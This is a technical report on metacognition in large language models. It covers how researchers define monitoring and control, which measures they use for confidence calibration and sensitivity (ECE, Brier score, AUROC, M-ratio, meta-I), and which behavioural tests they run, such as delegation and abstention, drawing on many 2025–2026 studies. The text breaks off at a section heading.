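# Metacognition in Large Language Models: Self-Monitoring, Self-Control and Systematic Bias

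## What metacognition means for a language model

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and regulating them based on what one notices. Students use it when they reread a chapter because they realise they haven't absorbed it, and witnesses use it when they decline to name a face they only half recognise. Psychologists first studied it in memory. In 1965 Josef Hart showed that people have a useful sense of whether they could remember something they can't recall at the moment, and in the following decade the child psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition", as Proust recounts in *Metacognition* (2025).

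Researchers have since applied the idea of metacognition to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's mistakes do less damage when it flags the answer as doubtful, checks it or declines to give it. Some mistakes are also systematic, consistently erring in the same direction. One explanation is that the models monitor and control their own processing too poorly to catch this bias. Testing this explanation requires a definition of metacognition that a model could clearly fail to meet.

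### Two levels

Much of the LLM research on metacognition borrows its definition from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which splits cognition into an object level and a meta level. The object level does the task, such as retrieving a name or solving an equation, and the meta level holds a working model of the object level. In monitoring, the meta level receives information from the object level. In control, it changes what the object level does by starting, continuing or stopping an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. A system that regulates itself needs both, because control alone gives the meta level no information about the object level.

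Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, illustrates the split with a student preparing for an exam. Reading, filling gaps by inference and memorising belong to the object level. Judging that she doesn't yet know one chapter well would be monitoring, and returning to it would be control.

Either monitoring or control can fail while the other works. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. Control can also work properly while relying on inaccurate monitoring. In one experiment they describe, students told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall then recalled 49%. The students stopped studying when they judged that they were ready, but that judgment was wrong. In other experiments, people's predictions of what they would later recognise were very consistent but had almost no validity. Nelson and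 Narens likened this to a fun-house mirror, which gives the same distorted image every time.

For a language model, first-order processing answers the question and second-order processing evaluates that process. These are roles, and one network might fill both. Ordinary software wrapped around the model can also fill the second-order role, in which case the metacognition belongs to the whole system.

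### A word with many uses

Papers on LLMs use "metacognition" to mean much more than this loop. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, survey the field and find no consensus on a definition. Often the word means only that a model reflects on a draft and revises it. Elsewhere it means a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define it as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance, which leaves out control. The taxonomy in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) also includes critical thinking, attitudes to knowledge and collaboration with AI, which makes the category so broad that it is little help in diagnosing a model's failures.

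From here on, this report uses "metacognition" in Nelson and Narens's sense, which includes both monitoring and control. A confidence score is evidence only about monitoring. Prompted revision counts as metacognitive control if the model revised because of a judgment about its draft, but a model that rewrites every answer on request is just following an instruction. For each finding, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, ask what exactly the model monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result affects later steps. Many findings answer the first two questions but not the third.

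This definition is functional and implies nothing about consciousness. A system could track its own reliability and act on that information without any conscious experience, and van Duijn and colleagues make the same point about functional capacities generally. Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a state becomes conscious when a higher-order mechanism monitors it. Anyone who accepts such a theory may draw conclusions about consciousness from evidence of monitoring, but those conclusions depend on the theory. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models with a benchmark built on the Nelson–Narens framework and declines to claim even that the models share a mechanism with people.

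Metacognition in the functional sense does not require words. Rhesus monkeys decline trials they would probably fail, and 20-month-old toddlers turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is. Proust describes a long dispute over whether such behavior is metacognition or simple learning from reward. One side holds that metacognition requires an explicit judgment about one's own mind. For language models, the broader definition without that requirement is more useful, because much of what might count as a monitoring signal never appears in the text.

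### How a model produces text, and where a signal could sit

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. The computation passes through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers in those layers are the model's activations. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. In post-training, they use human ratings or checkable answers to adjust it again, towards replies that people find helpful or that are correct. *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing* (2026) calls hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported, a structural property of these models because their training optimises for likely text rather than true text. That description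 fits the first stage of training better than post-training.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Each token a model generates influences every later one, so an early error can compound unless the model backtracks, as *Critique of impure reason* (2025) points out. A chain of thought is useful for metacognition because it gives the model room to backtrack before the user gets an answer.

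*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on invented drug names such as "dimicillin", which join made-up stems to real drug suffixes. The models generally accepted these names as real medicines more readily than pure nonsense such as "dimiglimto". The World Health Organization standardises many such suffixes to mark drug classes, so "antibiotic" is a likely continuation after "dimicillin" whether or not the drug exists. A pharmacist would make the same reasonable inference from the suffix, but she would also use metacognition to recognise that she had never heard of the drug, and would say so.

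A signal that something is off about dimicillin could sit in the token probabilities. If the model spreads its probability over many continuations, that spread (its entropy) is a rough sign of uncertainty. A more direct reading comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), whose method is to ask whether a thing is real or fictional, supply the opening words "It is", and compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

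p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The signal could also be present in the activations without reaching the probabilities. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes an example from Phi-2, a small open-weight model. Asked to complete a sentence about a mountain's height, Phi-2 gave 3,724 metres for the real Mount Cook and about 2,800 metres for the invented Mount Silverhorn. The entropies were 2.14 and 2.36, too close to tell the two apart. Inside the network, the real mountain brought up words such as "volcano" and "climbers", while the invented one brought up only plausible numbers. The analysis found a lack of retrieved facts for Silverhorn but no internal "hallucination flag", though the method cannot detect weak signals.

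Lastly, the model can write the signal down in words or numbers, such as "I am not aware of a drug by that name" or "60% sure". This is called verbalised confidence. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that written statements, token probabilities and activations carry different amounts of information about whether an answer is right, so a result for one does not transfer to the others.

Researchers can often extract more information from a network than the network uses. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that simple classifiers separated true from false statements almost perfectly on an easy test set. But the false statements were sentences like one naming Berlin as the capital of France. A wrong capital is also an unexpected word, so the classifiers could be detecting unexpected words rather than falsehood. Even a perfect classifier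 would only show that researchers can monitor the model. For the model to be monitoring itself, the same information would have to affect what it does next.

### Three places where it can break

Metacognition fails when the model has no signal that it has made an error, has a signal but does not report it, or has a signal but does not act on it.

**No signal.** The network may process dimicillin simply as an antibiotic, with no signal that the name is unfamiliar. Mo and colleagues found some support for this in two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They copied activations from one run into another to see which ones changed the answer. For drugs that the models recognised mainly by suffix, the suffix alone reproduced most of the effect of the full, real name. A signal of unfamiliarity might still exist elsewhere in the network, so this result makes "no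 signal" plausible but does not prove it. *D-Score* (2026) proposes a detector for unsupported claims to which the model assigns low internal belief, and acknowledges that the method depends on that low belief. It therefore cannot detect a false claim that the model represents as true. A steady signal that is unrelated to the error also belongs in this category.

A model can have an internal signal that it does not report. For example, when Phi-2 invented a height, its activations differed but its text was equally confident. Most responses that accepted a fake drug name also expressed no uncertainty. Asking the models in Mo and colleagues' test to reason before answering made them more likely to reject fake names, which suggests that they had some usable information they had not been using. But part of the change was general caution, because the same prompt also made them slightly more likely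 to reject real drugs.

A model can produce a signal about its own knowledge without acting on it. In the dimicillin example, it would write that it has no record of the drug and then recommend a dose. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) identifies this monitoring–control gap with Nelson and Narens's case of monitoring without control. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models gave a confidence score before and after each problem. Higher scores went with higher accuracy, but the length of the models' reasoning did not consistently rise or fall with the scores, so the models did not reliably work more on problems they rated as doubtful. When Cao and colleagues used outside software to trigger retries based on the scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%.

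A monitoring–control gap, in which a model fails to act on information about its own processing, is easy to confuse with a failure to use factual knowledge. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests that treated a drug's brand and generic names as different medicines, although they could match the names almost perfectly. The models failed to use their knowledge about drugs, but these results do not show that they had registered any conflict.

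Unless the model states its doubt, the user sees a confident paragraph about a nonexistent drug whether monitoring or control failed. Researchers often cannot distinguish these failures from behaviour alone. Cacioli asked models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and five of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly everything, right or wrong. Cacioli reads this pattern as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring. The difference matters for repair because a control loop cannot help if the monitoring signal it receives carries no information.

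Models also differ widely in how often they fail on invented things. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) gave 57 models 200 fabricated species names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. GPT-5-nano made something up for 0.5% of the names and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 92%. Larger models don't always do better. In Mo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, they relied on the suffix more than the 7-billion-parameter models did. None of the ten models in that test was a 2026 flagship, so the dimicillin results illustrate the failure but don't measure how common it is in the strongest systems.

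### Random error, miscalibration and bias

Suppose someone asks a model about dimicillin twenty times. If it calls the drug an antibiotic on some tries, a painkiller on others and non-existent on the rest, much of its error is random. If it says "antibiotic" every time, and does the same with other invented -cillin names, the error is a systematic bias: a repeatable shift of outputs in one direction. Mo and colleagues varied the invented stem ten times for each suffix and found the effect steadiest for classes of inhibitor drugs. (Their paper calls such stable suffixes few in one place and widespread in another, so the share is best left open.)

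Miscalibration is a fault in the second-order judgment in which stated confidence does not match accuracy, as when a model reports 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Either bias or miscalibration can occur without the other. For example, a model may be biased towards calling unfamiliar names antibiotics, but if it reports 40% confidence in those answers and is right 40% of the time, it is well calibrated on them.

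Biases also differ in their triggers. A social bias depends on the group a person belongs to or seems to belong to, as when the same CV gets a lower rating under a woman's name. A cognitive bias comes from how the system handles information, whoever the information is about. The suffix effect is cognitive. The two kinds can overlap, because a system that infers a drug's class from its name could use the same shortcut to infer a person's competence from theirs. Whether a shift is unfair has to be judged separately from whether it repeats.

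A repeatable bias may be harder to notice from inside than random error, and a little arithmetic explains why. Write each answer to a numerical question as

xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

where t is the truth, b the bias and eᵢ the random error on attempt i. A system that compares its own attempts sees how much they scatter, and the scatter depends only on e. The bias is the same in every attempt and drops out of the comparison. Averaging more attempts makes things worse in one respect: the answers settle ever more firmly on t + b, which looks like growing certainty.

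People seem to have a version of this problem. Proust reviews evidence that confidence may track how reproducible a decision is (its self-consistency) rather than how close it is to the truth. In two-choice questions, the confidence and speed of a person's answer predict whether most other people will choose the same option, correct or not. Fluency, or ease of processing, can also make an answer seem correct when it isn't. For a language model, a suffix that appears in dozens of real drug names is a very fluent cue.

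Self-monitoring is harder when a model's answers agree, but not impossible, because an internal trace may still exist. Phi-2's activations, for example, held a difference that did not appear in its output probabilities. People can also correct a feeling with general knowledge about themselves, which Proust calls concept-based monitoring. A model's equivalent would be a rule that a familiar ending in a drug's name does not prove that the drug exists. Applying such a rule means checking where the impression of knowledge came from, a step that people skip according to the theory of metacognitive myopia.

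## How self-monitoring is measured

Measures of self-monitoring compare a model's confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right. If a bias has made some answers wrong, a model that monitors itself well should be less confident in those answers than in the rest. However, confidence scores depend heavily on how researchers obtain them, and a bug in the grading program can reverse a finding.

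### Where the confidence score comes from

Researchers can read confidence from the model's token probabilities. For an answer of L tokens, a common score is

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the answer, p₂ to the second, and so on. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The score exists for every answer without any extra question to the model, but some commercial services don't expose the probabilities. It is also partly a measure of fluency, so a correct answer in an unusual wording can score low.

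Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is (verbalised confidence), or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree (output consistency). *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published methods into these three families. A result for one kind of score may not hold for another, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which signal each evaluation tests.

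Token probability can separate right answers from wrong ones better or worse than stated confidence does, depending on the text that comes before the answer when the probability is read. Many papers don't report that text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested its effect on answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, keeping each answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed. After a bare question, a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the figure was 76%, compared with 70% for stated confidence. The average token probability also rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, and a similar shift appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

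Verbalised confidence has a different weakness: models use very few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 after answering questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were correct.

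The clustering seems to come partly from a habit of writing round, high numbers. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models bunched their ratings closer to the top instead of spreading them over the new range. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range, and most ratings from every model were still multiples of five. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than 0 to 100 did, for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but a scale with only five steps was too coarse.

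Output consistency avoids the rating scale altogether. If a model answers K times and its most common answer is â, the score is the share of answers that match:

consistency = (1/K) Σ 1[aᵢ = â]

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement between sampled answers with verbalised confidence in three mid-sized open models that write long chains of thought: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On mathematics, a single stated confidence rating ranked right answers above wrong ones 71% of the time, and agreement between two samples did about equally well. Averaging the two signals over the same two samples gave 84%, higher than either signal alone reached with eight samples, so the two evidently carry different information. Sampling takes a lot of compute in these models because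 every sample is another full chain of thought. Agreement between samples also cannot reveal a bias that they share.

A shortcut for multiple-choice questions is to use the probabilities of the options to measure directly how concentrated the answers would be. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses this shortcut when training models to predict their own accuracy.

### Calibration and sensitivity

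Once each answer has a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1 and a grade aᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), there are several ways to compare them. The most common is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

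The Brier score skips the bins and takes the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ)²

Zero is perfect for both. Type-2 AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures metacognitive sensitivity instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

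AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them completely. Psychologists call judgments about one's own answers "type 2" and the task itself "type 1".

Two hypothetical models show how much results can differ between these measures. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Model A states 70% confidence every time. Model B states 90% confidence on 70 answers, 60 of which are right, and 60% on the other 30, 10 of which are right.

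Model A's calibration error is 0, because 70% confidence goes with 70% accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. For model B,

ECE = 0.7 × |0.857 − 0.90| + 0.3 × |0.333 − 0.60| = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11

AUROC compares each of B's 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs, and the ratings tie in (60 × 10) + (10 × 20) = 800. With each tie counted as half, B's AUROC is 1,600 / 2,100, or about 0.76.

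A has the lower calibration error, but B is more useful to a hospital that wants to pass on only reliable answers. With A, the hospital has no basis for choosing among answers, so accuracy stays at 70% however many it withholds. With B, it can withhold the 30 low-confidence answers, and 60 of the remaining 70 are right, or 86%. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same argument with a similar pair of models and concludes that calibration error "rewards the wrong model".

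The Brier score ranks A and B correctly, at 0.21 and 0.175, by combining calibration, sensitivity and question difficulty into one number. A bad score therefore doesn't identify the fault. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a model listed as Flash answered 8 of 12 items correctly, with an average confidence of 99.4 on the right answers and 100 on the wrong ones. Its factual errors and unvarying confidence together produced a Brier score of about 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by reporting a confidence of 50 every time.

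AUROC measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, which calibration error can miss. But it uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't measure whether their values are accurate. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person's AUROC is a perfect 1, even though every answer rated 99% is wrong.

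### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

*The future of metacognition research* points out that AUROC also depends on how good the model is at the task itself. Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory, which they developed for experiments on perception. It applies to tasks with two kinds of item and two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone.

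Suppose each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence, x. This evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of +d′/2 for positive sentences and −d′/2 for negative ones. The model answers "positive" whenever x is above a criterion, c, which is a cut-off on the evidence rather than a confidence rating. The distance between the two means, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the model can tell positive sentences from negative ones.

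Researchers can't see x, but they can count answers. Let H be the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive (hits) and F the share of negative sentences that it calls positive (false alarms). Writing z for the function that turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has z-values of about +1 and −1, which give a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of about 0. A model biased towards answering "positive" would have more hits and more false alarms. Its criterion would change but its d′ could stay the same, so the method can separate ability from a preference for one answer.

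When the evidence x is far from the criterion c, the answer is usually right, and when it is close, the answer is right only slightly more often than chance. An ideal observer would therefore base its confidence on the distance between x and c, in which case d′ and c completely determine how often it is confident when right and how often when wrong. Fleming and Lau illustrate this in *How to measure metacognition* with the extreme case where d′ is 0. Every right answer is then due to luck, so no amount of introspection could distinguish right answers from errors.

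Ability at the task thus limits how high sensitivity can be. For an ideal observer with no preference for either answer, the model above gives an AUROC of about 0.67 at 70% accuracy and about 0.86 at 90% accuracy. Two systems can use their evidence equally well and still get very different AUROCs because one is better at the task.

Meta-d′ removes this advantage by working backwards. For every possible cut-off on the confidence scale, researchers compute the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it. Plotted against each other, these shares trace the type-2 curve whose area is the AUROC. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed curve. Since it is in the same units as d′, the two can form a ratio:

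M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information used to choose the answers. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, and the ratings miss some of that information. A ratio above 1 means that the ratings reflect information that was not used to choose the answers. This can happen when evidence keeps arriving after the choice, as when a person presses a button and immediately realises it was the wrong one. If Model B's questions had been of this two-choice kind, its AUROC of 0.76 would be above the ceiling of 0.67, so its M-ratio would be greater than 1.

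Servajean and Servajean applied the standard method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, using at least 10,000 trials for each of three genuine two-choice tasks. All the M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1, so the models' confidence ratings were informative but fell short of the ideal. In one task, the models had to detect whether a sentence was missing a "the". GPT-5 was much better at this than the other models, with a d′ more than twice that of either, but it was not clearly better at monitoring itself, because its lead in M-ratio was too uncertain to matter in practice.

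M-ratio also has problems. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on human data and found all of them valid, but many depended strongly on task performance, even though some are meant to remove its influence. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, so a person measured twice could get different scores. M-ratio also needs a reasonable number of errors and a spread of confidence ratings, and strong models often produce neither. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) treated its M-ratios as exploratory because the dataset was small, accuracy was often near perfect and confidence stayed within a narrow range.

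### Open-ended answers

People mostly ask chatbots questions with more than two possible answers. When someone asks who wrote a novel, the question isn't one of two kinds of item, and the model doesn't choose between two responses. Hits and false alarms therefore can't be counted, so d′ is undefined and there is nothing to compare meta-d′ with.

Researchers can force the calculation by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of item and confidence as the response. But d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of grades against ratings, so their ratio (the M-ratio) is close to 1 regardless of the model. Cacioli used this method in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but has since abandoned it. The current version, dated 30 July 2026, shows that the resulting M-ratios mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. Liu and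 colleagues' survey describes the older method and its M-ratios, so that part of the survey is out of date.

Dai and Wang's rating-scale study has a related problem. They report that moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised every model's M-ratio, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. But their d′ also comes from confidence ratings and grades, not from the answers alone. Their meta-d′ is easier to interpret by itself, since it measures how well ratings above a fixed cut-off separate right answers from wrong ones. It also rose for every model, by 0.03 to 0.12. These results are decent evidence that the shorter scale makes ratings somewhat more informative, but weak evidence about efficiency.

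For open-ended questions, Cacioli now uses a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. Meta-I is the amount by which knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right:

meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H is entropy, measured in bits. It is 1 bit when an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong and 0 when the outcome is certain. For models A and B, each right 70% of the time, H(correct) is 0.88 bits. Knowing A's confidence doesn't change the 70% chance that its answer is right, so A's meta-I is 0. Knowing B's confidence changes that chance to either 86% or 33%, which lowers the average entropy to 0.69 bits, so B's meta-I is 0.19 bits. Dividing this by the original 0.88 gives 0.22, so B's ratings remove about 22% of the uncertainty over which of its answers are right.

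Meta-I does not assume normal distributions and works with any number of possible answers. But it ignores the direction of the relationship between confidence and correctness, so a model that was reliably less confident when right would score well. Small samples inflate the score. Cacioli corrects for this by repeatedly shuffling the ratings and subtracting the score that chance alone produces. The normalised version measures efficiency more loosely than the M-ratio, because it divides by the total uncertainty about correctness rather than by what an ideal observer with the model's ability could achieve.

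Cacioli applied the normalised measure to the token probabilities of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 0.30 for Llama-3-8B-Base, the version of Llama without post-training. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. When each model kept only the half of its answers with the highest token scores, Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy rose by 26 points, from 48% to 74%, and Gemma's by 17, from 63% to 80%. Gemma was still more accurate, so it is the better choice for a user who cares only about the final error rate. In this sample, meta-I ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, so its advantage over AUROC is so far theoretical.

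The same paper shows how much the results depend on how answers are graded. Its first two versions reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. But the automatic grader often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, which penalised the wordier model. After Cacioli fixed this, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose by 13 points and the perfect inverse ranking disappeared. On a second question set, there was no relationship between accuracy and how informative confidence was.

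*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) had earlier used the same data to present Mistral-7B-Instruct as a model with worse calibration error than Llama-3-8B-Instruct but better sensitivity. On the corrected grades, Llama has the better sensitivity, so this example no longer shows that calibration error can hide sensitivity, although models A and B still do. Even the improved grader marks some right answers as wrong, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

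### Measuring what models do instead

A model's confidence rating may only imitate what people write when they are sure. Some experiments therefore replace the rating with a decision that the model can make well only if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

The simplest decision is whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when

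p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 80% with a penalty of 4. As the penalty rises, a model with good monitoring and control should abstain more, starting with its least reliable answers.

Abstention alone is ambiguous evidence of self-monitoring, because a cautious model may decline hard and easy questions alike. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) therefore first measures token confidence and verbal confidence, then checks whether they predict which questions the model declines. Cautionary language in the prompt can also lead a model to abstain without self-monitoring. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) ran its abstention test with and without such language, so that the wording could not account for the whole result.

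Servajean and Servajean tested control without giving models the option to abstain. They told three models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk, and all three shifted their criterion c away from that answer. The shift is sensible, but it measures an overall change in policy and doesn't show whether the models could identify which particular answers were doubtful.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) uses an approach from research on animals, inferring self-monitoring from behaviour instead of self-ratings. In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions separately, and the model is shown how often the teammate is right. The model then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. If it can predict which questions it is likely to get wrong, it should delegate them.

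A model could also play this game well without monitoring itself, by delegating questions that look hard, such as long ones about quantum chemistry. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for visible signs of difficulty and tested whether the model's own uncertainty still predicted delegation. Across 17 models from several providers, the remaining correlations were at most about 0.3 to 0.5 and varied between question sets. Visible difficulty also strongly influenced delegation. Newer models did better, although the models named in the results, such as GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. The controls can't account for every clue in a question, and a model may have learned during post-training which topics it tends to get wrong, which would be useful self-knowledge but not monitoring of its current answer.

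Ackerman's second test measures whether a model can predict its own answer. In the Second Chance Game, the experimenter tells the model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. In a comparison condition, the experimenter says only that the previous response was lost. The model is meant to work out what it would have answered and avoid that, but it could also succeed sometimes by changing its answer at random. After Ackerman checked for this and other shortcuts, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed on both question sets. Performance on this game did not correlate with performance on the delegation test, so neither test can replace the other.

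### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

Cacioli's 20-model benchmark is the broadest of the behavioural tests. It adapts a 1996 experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith, in which people answered questions and then decided which answers to volunteer. The benchmark has 524 items in six groups: learning the rules of invented words, judging factual claims, social reasoning, attention, comparing quantities, and deciding whether to seek help. After each answer in the first five groups, the model must decide whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is right.

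The main score is the withdraw delta:

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that withdraws everything scores 0, and so does a model that withdraws nothing. Keeping and withdrawing amount to a confidence scale with two levels, and on such a scale AUROC equals ½ + Δ/2. If model B withdrew its 30 low-confidence answers, its delta would be 20/30 − 10/70 = 0.52, which again gives 0.76. The same conversion puts the battery's results on a familiar scale:

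| Model | Accuracy rank (of 19) | Withdraw delta | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | +39.4% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | +31.6% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | +27.9% | 0.64 |
| GLM-5 | 1 | +14.6% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | +5.1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | +1.5% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0% | 0.50 |

The ranking leaves out the twentieth model, DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew more than 90% of its answers although nearly all of them were right. The battery also produces an overall score, but that score partly depends on accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest, 0.943, even though it kept almost every answer.

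Delta can vary widely between tasks, which averages hide. Claude Sonnet 4.6's delta was 8% on learning invented words and 93% on comparing quantities, so a result from one kind of task is a poor guide to another. Model size had no consistent effect on delta. On the factual claims, delta rose with size among the GPT-5.4 models, fell among the Qwen models and stayed flat among the Gemma models. The closest example of a systematic error without a warning signal comes from six trick questions in the learning group. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one.

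Cacioli describes the rankings by accuracy and by withdraw delta as largely inverted, but in the battery's own figures the correlation between the two is slightly positive and close to zero (0.16). The paper also cites as independent support the inverse pattern from *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which Cacioli has since withdrawn.

On the help-seeking items, a model chooses whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter, before seeing whether it can solve the problem. A hint can never earn more than half credit, so a model should answer directly whenever it has at least an even chance of being right, and a strong model will rarely have a reason to do anything else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time and scored 0.91, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked for more hints, scored 0.80. Cacioli takes Sonnet's result as a sign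 that it monitors its answers without regulating its approach, but a strong model that did regulate its approach could also answer directly this often.

A model's decision to keep or withdraw an answer may also reflect a general style of responding more than doubt about that answer. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) addresses this with checks from clinical psychology, where questionnaires are designed to detect people who deny every problem or claim every symptom. Applied to the same data, the checks ruled out DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. On 37% of the items it got right, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew its answer but also bet that it was correct, so its withdrawals should not be read as doubt.

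Passing the checks doesn't prove that a model monitors itself. A simulated policy that kept 80% of answers at random also passed, because the checks screen for extreme patterns. A more direct test is whether a model keeps its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. Of the 16 models that were not ruled out, 14 showed a statistically reliable relationship between keeping an answer and being correct, but the average correlation was only 0.18. Each model took the battery just once, so nobody yet knows how much these scores would change on a second attempt.

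## What a model's confidence tracks

Language models can predict their own accuracy to some degree. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that when models had only been pretrained, the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice options matched fairly well how often those options were correct. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, cite later work in which post-training on human ratings made the match worse.

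A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average whether that confidence depends on the truth of the answer, how settled the model is on it, how hard the question looks, or how confident a speaker would normally sound in that situation. A capable model is usually settled on true answers, so these explanations predict the same thing on most questions. They predict different things when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, the kind of error a systematic bias produces.

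### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

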